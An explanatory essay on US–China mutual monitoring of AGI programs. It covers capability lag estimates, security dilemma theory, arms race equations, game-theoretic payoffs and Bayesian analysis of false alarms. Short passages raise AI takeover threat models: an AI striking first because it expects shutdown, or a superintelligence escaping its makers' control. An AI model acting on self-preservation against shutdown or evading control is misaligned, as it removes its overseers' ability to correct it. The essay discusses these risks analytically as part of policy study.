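# How the United States and China Watch Each Other's AGI Programs, and How Watching Can Speed Up a Race

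## What the United States and China are watching each other build

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and each government studies the other's companies, spending, plans and speeches to work out where its AI development is heading. Much of this watching concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have moved earlier quickly since then, and a few writers think AGI is already here. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a government's own experts would disagree about whether a rival had built it.

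Superintelligence, the stronger idea, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it would perhaps be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. The word became harder to use on September 29, 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) points out that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so only the name changes. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate. The one-word spelling keeps the older, stronger sense, but a Pentagon paper on "Super Intelligence" may now concern ordinary software.

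A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train a model and run it for users. It comes mostly from specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia is their best-known designer. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and build on it, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains. A closed model stays on machines the developer owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet. The strongest American models are closed, while most of the strongest Chinese ones are open-weight.

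### Why being first might matter

The argument that one country could gain a lasting advantage starts with AI that does AI research. If each generation of models helps to build a better one, progress could speed up sharply, a process that theorists call an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it a few months ahead might pull away so fast that nobody could catch up. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that the resulting AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing a missile defense that nothing gets through.

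Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, calls this the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses the usual term for the prize, a "decisive strategic advantage". Officials tend to speak more loosely than theorists. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the judgment on which the White House built its July 2025 plan, that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The reason given in the plan is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. That is a much milder claim than permanent supremacy, though foreign readers may understandably remember the word "dominance".

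Critics dispute every step of the argument. Some say that good ideas would still have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow any intelligence explosion. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it makes much difference. Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. A lead of a few months could therefore disappear before the military used it, unless Washington were willing to launch an all-out surprise attack with an untested system.

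The disagreement is about the speed of progress. Graylin considers a four-year monopoly short, but it would seem long to someone who expects a century of progress in a decade. No current experiment can settle this. The belief in rapid progress has effects whether or not it is true. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

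### Who does the watching

American intelligence agencies followed Chinese technology long before anyone worried about AGI. The CIA does this mainly through human sources and the National Security Agency by intercepting communications. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House also asked agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that bear on national security. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the White House wanted the Department of Energy, the National Security Council and the federal AI testing center to assess what those projects mean. That December, Congress used the annual defense law to set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' trajectories and, according to Lawfare, plan for systems such as AGI. The committee must report to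 Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

The testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. American developers let it examine their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI also has orders to evaluate Chinese frontier models, compare "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and judge the state of international competition. Open weights make Chinese models much easier to test. In April 2026, CAISI staff tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model by running it on Nvidia chips under their own control. No Chinese office can run the best American models this way without stealing them.

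Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on relations between the two countries. In 2024 the commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Think tanks add their own analysis, often within days of a development. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. By the end of the month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) carried an analysis by Chris McGuire comparing the company's claim of parity with the best American models to a government assessment.

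The main body on the Chinese side is the Ministry of State Security, founded in 1983. It combines foreign espionage with counterintelligence at home, which in the United States are handled mainly by the CIA and the FBI. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large research institute in Beijing, is affiliated with the ministry. Its scholars publish in journals, attend conferences abroad and meet foreign counterparts, so it is both a think tank and a channel into the intelligence system.

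China also has a separate, much less secret network of organizations that collects foreign science from open sources. The central one, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, was founded in 1956 and reports to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The armed forces, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the provinces have their own. Staff at these organizations read foreign papers, patents and conference proceedings and write digests for officials, laboratories and companies. The Chinese name for the work, *qingbao*, can mean "information" or "intelligence".

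Much of this reading also happens in public. In September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese version of a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Huxiu's headline presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts. The translator's introduction called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and recommended it as a guide to how Americans see Chinese AI.

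Analysts in both countries track physical indicators, such as chip purchases, data centers and electricity supply, and financial ones, such as company spending, state budgets and shareholdings. They test released models, read technical papers, and note which researchers change employers or stop publishing. They also study leaders' speeches, laws, military contracts and official plans, such as China's 2017 plan. Most of these indicators are inconclusive on their own. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

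Graylin writes that neither government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's innovations before the company became prominent in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that its model, apparently as good as American ones for less money, surprised many US national security officials. But Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI recalled that before the company released its first reasoning model, it had told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of the competition. By a later calculation, DeepSeek's R1 model trailed by 130 days, or a little over four months. The timing may therefore have surprised officials less than the price and the fact that the firm was little known.

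### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies lead, but the size of the lead depends on the test, and most public estimates cover only models that outsiders can use. The 130-day figure comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who published his latest estimate on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Other estimates come from CAISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research group Epoch AI.

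| Source and date | Model that trails | Yardstick | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a broad score | 93 days |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, any country | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |

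Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and the leader by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, and it was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) records that the programmer Simon Willison was already trying the model through Moonshot's paid service on October 23, and counting from then would shorten the lag to 52 days. Among open-weight models alone, China is ahead, since the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trails the frontier by 177 days. Raschka also cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which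 is what a foreign government would most like to know.

CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from a different method, borrowed from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability level θ and each question a difficulty δ. The model's chance of answering correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty. Fitting this formula to the results of many models puts them on one scale, on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than twelve times DeepSeek's.

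DeepSeek's own figures were more favorable, putting V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. The estimates differ largely because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a private software test that CAISI built, and that no developer could have trained for, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both parties have a stake in the results. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks it reported, and when CAISI published its first study of the company in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's estimate is harder to dismiss because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

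Cyber tests also show a wide gap between the two countries' top models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on a target, while the same American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

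It is clearer that the gap is narrowing than how large it is. UK AISI had put the cyber lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures the gap as a percentage of performance, found a record low of 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A lag of three to eight months seems a fair estimate for China's best public models, probably closer to three months on well-known tests and closer to eight on unfamiliar ones.

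Private companies do most of the frontier work in both countries. Graylin describes Chinese labs as rivals fighting to survive. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling model access abroad, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) earns over 60% from installing systems on business customers' premises. But the Chinese state can steer Chinese labs when it thinks a critical interest is at stake, and it has recently pushed the leading ones to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

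The two countries' labs differ more sharply in their access to chips. American labs have plentiful Nvidia hardware and spend heavily on it. US export controls keep the best of that hardware from Chinese labs, and Chinese substitutes are one to two generations behind, so Chinese developers have worked hard at efficiency. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Because Moonshot published the model's weights, other companies could run it on their own machines.

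Washington later allowed sales of one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, but Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin reports that, as of spring 2026, remarks by Lutnick suggested none had been sold. One American analyst could take that as a sign that China is in no hurry to reach AGI. Another could conclude that China is making itself immune to American pressure before a contest it expects. If the first reading is right, watching has calmed a fear. If Washington acts on the second and is wrong, it may give Beijing a reason to hurry, a trap that international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

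## The security dilemma and how a spiral works

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each gathers power in case the others attack. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first state more to fear. He wrote that since nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely secure, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

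The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same trap in *History and Human Relations* (1951), with more attention to what each side fails to see. A government knows that it means no harm and tends to assume that its rival knows this too. But the rival sees the weapons and has to guess what they are for.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, did most to turn the idea into a theory. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he pointed out that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states rarely have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British objected, correctly, that it could only be a weapon against them, but they often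 overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

The dilemma is worse when leaders do not know they are in one. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, only a guilty country would object. An American official who thinks chip export controls are purely protective could likewise see China's efforts to make its own chips as proof of guilt.

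Scholars in both countries know the theory. 员 (2015), then a doctoral student at Peking University, published a study of Herz in the hope that his work would help governments out of such dilemmas. At the time, none of Herz's books had been translated into Chinese. The officials who set AI policy in either capital may not think in these terms.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the dilemma can be severe or almost absent, depending on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack or to defend. When defense has the advantage, a state's new forces add more to its own safety than they take from its neighbor's. The other is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

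Nuclear missiles show why the second variable matters. In the 1970s, missiles on submarines could destroy cities in retaliation, but they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and of little use for finding enemy submarines. Each superpower could therefore build more of them without endangering the other's ability to strike back. Missiles on land could destroy either cities or the other side's missiles, so a cautious government might build many of them, and so might an aggressive one. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

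| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but both sides can be reasonably safe |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; defenders get a warning | Doubly stable |

AI belongs in the top row because the same chips and data centers can train a model for office work or for cyberattacks, and often one model can do both. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and are spread across the whole economy. An inspector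 with enough access to distinguish them would also see a country's military and commercial secrets.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make an exception for superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and would stand apart from ordinary AI work until it succeeded. Satellites can show that a data center exists, but they are much less help in determining its purpose, because private companies also build enormous data centers to train general-purpose models and sell access to them. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would become harder still if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

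AI's column is less obvious. Fearon notes that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep other means of delivery in reserve. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI is still safe from conquest, and the United States and China are in the top right cell. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, building it first would be like winning with a surprise attack, and they would be in the top left cell.

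The top right seems to fit today's AI better, but leaders act on what they believe. Jervis thought the technology of the early 1900s put Europe in the safest of the four worlds, since Germany and France could both have made themselves secure with strong defenses. Their leaders believed that attack had a big advantage, so they behaved much as if they were in the most dangerous one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that beliefs about AGI could matter in the same way.

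### When firmness provokes and when concession invites

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, usually illustrated by the approach to the First World War, each side mainly wants security, so threats and new weapons frighten it into responding, and reassurance calms it. In the deterrence model, usually illustrated by the 1930s, one side wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so a concession encourages it to ask for more. A policy that works under one model may therefore be disastrous under the other.

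A government that knows about spirals can still choose the wrong model. Many British leaders believed that needless hostility had partly caused the First World War. Jervis argues that this belief helped persuade them that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they tried to satisfy an aggressor as though he were merely insecure.

A rival that spends heavily or arms faster after a threat fits both the spiral and deterrence models, since a frightened state would do so and so would an ambitious one determined to stay ahead. Its behavior is more informative when it could take advantage of restraint at little risk. If Washington relaxed a restriction, some restraint from Beijing in return would support the spiral model, while using the opening to press harder would support the deterrence model. Jervis therefore recommends breaking large bargains into small ones, so that each side can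 see how the other behaves before it has much to lose.

Timing also helps, because a program that began before the step that supposedly provoked it needs another explanation. Where equipment comes in defensive and offensive kinds, the choice between them is also evidence, since a state that pays extra for the less threatening kind is giving up something an aggressor would want. Internal documents would be better evidence than any of these if they showed whether officials justified a budget by the rival's actions or by their own ambitions. Even then, the answer might not stay true, because leaders and their aims change.

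### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. Let x be one country's effort and y the other's. For AI, effort could mean annual spending on frontier models. The rates at which the two efforts change are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other. The terms with a and b represent cost and fatigue, which slow a country more as its own effort grows. Richardson used g and h for grievances, meaning a country's reasons to arm even if its rival had no weapons. In an AI version, g and h would also have to include the hope of profit.

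Efforts stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving for x gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

and the formula for y has the same form. The two countries settle at these levels only if ab > kl, which means that drag must outweigh reaction. Setting a, b, g and h all to 1 shows how much the reactions matter.

| Strength of reaction (k = l) | Level at which each side settles | Share of effort that is reaction |
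|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | Half |
| 0.9 | 10 | Nine-tenths |
| 1.1 | None: effort grows without limit | Rises over time |

The two countries' own motives are the same in every row. When each reacts to the other at a strength of 0.9, each ends up making ten times the effort that either would have chosen alone. Early on, an observer could not easily tell this case from the runaway case, where the reaction strength is 1.1. If both countries begin at zero, each side's effort after two units of time is 1.8 at a strength of 0.9 and 2.2 at 1.1. After 30 units, each side's effort is 9.5 in the first case and 191 in the second.

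A spiral can also look like two countries pursuing their own goals. Countries that ignore each other but have twice the internal motive (g = h = 2) settle at an effort of 2, the same as the pair in the table with a reaction strength of 0.5. Parallel growth in American and Chinese AI spending is therefore weak evidence of a spiral. A better test is a change that directly affects only one country. Suppose American companies find a profitable new market that raises g from 1 to 2. If neither country reacts to the other, China's effort stays where it was. With a reaction strength of 0.5 on both sides, China's effort rises from 2 to about 2.7, even though its internal motive hasn't changed.

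Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In practice, governments can change their minds or run out of money. The equations also assume that each side sees the other's effort accurately. If each side overestimated the other's effort by a quarter, a reaction strength of 0.9 would have the same effect as one of 1.125, and a race that should have settled at 10 would grow without limit. Overestimating a rival can therefore cause a runaway spiral even when neither government reacts especially strongly.

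### Two games with different endings

Countries in Richardson's model react automatically, whereas in game theory they choose, and the result depends on how they rank four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only the first races, or only the second races. Leaving out one of these outcomes can determine the conclusion in advance. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered the cases in which Britain built one, Russia built one, or both did, but not the case in which neither did, and it recommended building.

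In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, which Jervis called a stag hunt, each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only if it fears the other will. The payoffs below are illustrative, and those for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

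| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only when p is more than two-thirds. Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back.

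Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but anything that powerful could also provoke a war before it was finished, escape its makers' control, or allow a small group to seize power at home. They conclude that even the likely winner should prefer that nobody build it. In their example, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. It should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they think that inspection could be far from perfect and still work.

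That low threshold depends heavily on the last number, the value of lone restraint. If that value is −20 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from 11% to 72%. A government that expected to lose its independence might well choose −20. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and he found it in the American debate over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the program thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but its advocates thought catastrophe would then be almost certain.

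Katzke and Futerman use a hypothetical to show how little suspicion it can take for a government to build superintelligence. In their example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers any result of that as disastrous as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the superintelligence, despite the 10% risk to humanity.

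Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND take the other view in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, because a country that was sure its rival would hold back would have even more reason to race. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing violations.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise this game. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is correct, but on their revised figures racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case depends on a further argument, that one country's choice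 affects the other's. Racing persuades the rival that it must race too, while a country that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence.

Repetition is another way out of a prisoner's dilemma. When players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can punish a betrayal later, which can make cooperation the sensible choice. A decisive advantage from AGI would end the game, leaving no later round for punishment. Leaders who think such an advantage is possible therefore have less reason to rely on the repeated bargaining that helped in other rivalries.

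### Why superintelligence might make the dilemma worse

Rendall and colleagues rest their argument on several premises, some much firmer than others. They begin with an intelligence explosion, which might give one state a decisive advantage. States that feared a rival would gain such an advantage have sometimes started preventive wars. Because AI capabilities are so hard to measure, two governments could also enter a crisis each expecting to win, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

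Rendall and colleagues add a danger that Herz and Jervis did not have to consider, that the weapon itself might become a party to the conflict. People might fear that an advanced AI was about to escape their control, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, so an American race could create the competitor it was supposed to beat.

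The premise about measurement is the best supported, judging by the disagreements over the size of America's current lead. The premise about decisive advantage is the weakest, but the argument can hold without it, because the two countries only have to believe such an advantage is possible to race for it. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers a race in which the advantage turns out to be unattainable. Both countries could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with more powerful weapons and no winner.

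It is uncertain whether governments hold that belief. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which they give as a reason to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over it. The same disbelief should also weaken the urge to race. Rendall and colleagues also take Washington's repeated loosening of controls on advanced chips as a sign that it has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. The sharpened dilemma is therefore mostly a forecast, which would become more accurate as more officials came to believe in an intelligence explosion.

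Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, draws nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty. She thinks the danger lies in the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but a country that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

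### When a state wants more than security

All of this assumes that both sides would be content with security. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, explains that Jervis's theory is about how states with compatible goals still end up competing. Glaser calls states "greedy" if they would expand even when they felt secure. If either the United States or China is greedy, their aims really do conflict, and better information might confirm their fears.

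Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, took the objection further in 1997. He argued that states that want only security can usually prove it by making gestures that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. If they can, a rivalry that lasts for decades suggests at least one of the rivals wants more than security.

This is a serious objection to explaining every rivalry as a misunderstanding, but it is weaker for AI than for tanks or missiles. A government can destroy missiles in front of foreign inspectors, but it would struggle to prove that no secret training run was under way. If a short lead could be decisive, the most convincing gestures would also be the most dangerous. Two governments might fail to reassure each other for these reasons alone.

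The two games above express the same disagreement in numbers. A country that values racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3 wants to get ahead of its rival as well as to be safe from it. A country with the trust dilemma's payoffs wants mainly to be safe. Suppose both countries want mainly to be safe, but each sees a 40% chance that the other is greedy and also wants to get ahead. Each can then be at most 60% confident of the other's restraint, which is below the two-thirds it needs, so both race and a spiral begins even though neither is greedy.

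American writers usually raise this suspicion about China, but Chinese readers can find grounds to suspect the United States too. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. They note that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. Amodei does not speak for the US government, and may well regard superiority as a way to protect democracies. But in Jervis's most dangerous world, where only the strongest side is safe, a state that wants security and a state that wants dominance would act in much the same way.

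A state can also be both greedy and insecure. Firmness may then discourage its ambitions while adding to its fears, and concessions may do the reverse. The sensible response would be to protect oneself without threatening the rival, for example by defending one's own computer networks without preparing to attack the rival's. That is difficult with AI because a model that can find weaknesses in a country's own networks can usually find them in its rival's too.

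## Why signs of a rival's program give false alarms

A government cannot directly see whether its rival wants safety or dominance, so it relies on indicators, the observable signs that analysts treat as evidence of a program. It most fears a crash program, a concentrated, state-directed effort, like the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI as fast as possible. A false alarm is a report of a crash program that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to detect one that does. False alarms come easily with AI because companies that only want to sell it do most of the things a crash program would do.

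### Ordinary business looks much the same

Every large cloud company buys advanced chips in bulk. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Electricity use is also hard to interpret. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and a load that size is hard to hide on a power grid. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw heavy, constant power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds nothing in a medium-sized site's load to distinguish AI chips from a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. Even when analysts know they are looking at a data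 center, they cannot tell from its power use whether the chips are training a secret model or answering customers' questions. The data traffic that could show the difference mostly stays inside the building.

The Washington Times described a Chinese AI data center that sits about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan and belongs partly to companies under US sanctions. Its location and ownership look suspicious, but investigators from Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that it supported DeepSeek-based assistants able to handle about 7,000 conversations per second, which sounds like customer service. They also found that the project's main backers had ties to the Chinese military. Both findings can be true, and neither establishes what the site is for.

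A burst of hiring may mean that the state is gathering scientists, or that a startup has just raised money. A lab that stops publishing may have joined a secret project, or it may no longer want to help its competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges governments to protect the weights of the most capable models from theft by terrorists and others. A lab that secured its weights for this reason would also become harder for a foreign government to monitor.

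Speeches can also cause false alarms. Arnold observes that the major American labs all name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while the top Chinese labs speak of the national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese readers can take the American language as a bid for supremacy, and Americans can take the Chinese language as a sign that the state directs the labs. But companies in both countries also talk this way to win the money and goodwill they need.

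### How much one sign should count

Intelligence analysts usually have to judge from incomplete evidence, so Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, wanted the CIA to take probability theory seriously. Bayes' theorem is the rule for how much evidence should change a probability. It requires estimates of how often a sign appears when there is a crash program and how often it appears when there isn't.

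Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that the rival has a crash program. A certain sign, perhaps a very large chip purchase, appears 80% of the time if there is a program and 30% of the time if there is not. After seeing the sign, the analyst should put the chance at

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.04 / 0.325 ≈ 12%

In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a crash program, and 40 of those would show the sign. The other 950 would involve no crash program, but 285 would show the sign anyway. An analyst who raised the alarm every time the sign appeared would do so 325 times and be wrong 285 times. Analysts make this mistake when they remember that 80% of crash programs show the sign but forget how many ordinary booms do too. If the sign did not appear, the chance of a crash program would fall to about 1.5%.

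More signs help if they are independent. Each one of the same strength multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7.

| Starting chance | After one sign | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 30% | 53% | 75% | 89% |

Chips, data centers and power are not independent signs of a rival's program, because anyone who buys 100,000 chips needs a building to house them and electricity to run them. An analyst who counts them as three separate signs raises the estimated probability of a program from 5% to 50% based on what is really one fact. Counting several reports from one source as separate evidence has the same effect.

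The table also shows why sensible people disagree. Someone who starts at 5% and someone who starts at 30% can look at the same chip purchase and end up at 12% and 53% without either making a mistake. Nobody can settle the starting number, because there is no history of AGI crash programs to count.

### Why watchers lean toward alarm

A 12% chance may still be enough to act on. Let M be the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, and assume that a precaution works if the threat is real. Acting makes sense when the probability of a program exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, so even an official who understands the arithmetic should act at 12%. If a miss would be twenty times as bad, the threshold falls below 5%, and the official should act before seeing any sign. People who think superintelligence would let a rival dominate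 them forever will set M very high.

This calculation depends on F, which will be too low if it includes the expense of a precaution but not the harm from the rival's response. If that response triples F, a miss is only 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm instead of ten times, and the threshold rises from 9% to 23%, so a 12% chance would no longer justify acting.

Planning for the worst can also change what planners believe. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter in a book written for CIA analysts (Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*), warns that working out a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Officials who spend a month working through scenarios of a Chinese breakthrough may end up more worried about one without learning anything new about China.

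Mirror-imaging is the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as you would in its place. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that many American security analysts understand the stakes of superintelligence, and then write that "we should assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert". They may be right, but what Americans think is poor evidence of what Chinese officials think. Mirror-imaging can also lead people to underestimate a threat. Some historians believe that Neville Chamberlain, who wanted peace, found it hard to imagine that Hitler did not.

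Watchers also tend to see a rival as more unified than it is. Jervis included this tendency in his 1968 hypotheses about misperception, along with the tendency to see other states as more hostile than they are, according to notes on adambrown.info. Heuer argues in a chapter published as the CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999) that people see a plan because it makes a more coherent story than a series of accidents and bureaucratic bargains. During the Second World War, Londoners chose where to live based on theories about where German bombs would fall, but researchers later found that the hits were close to random.

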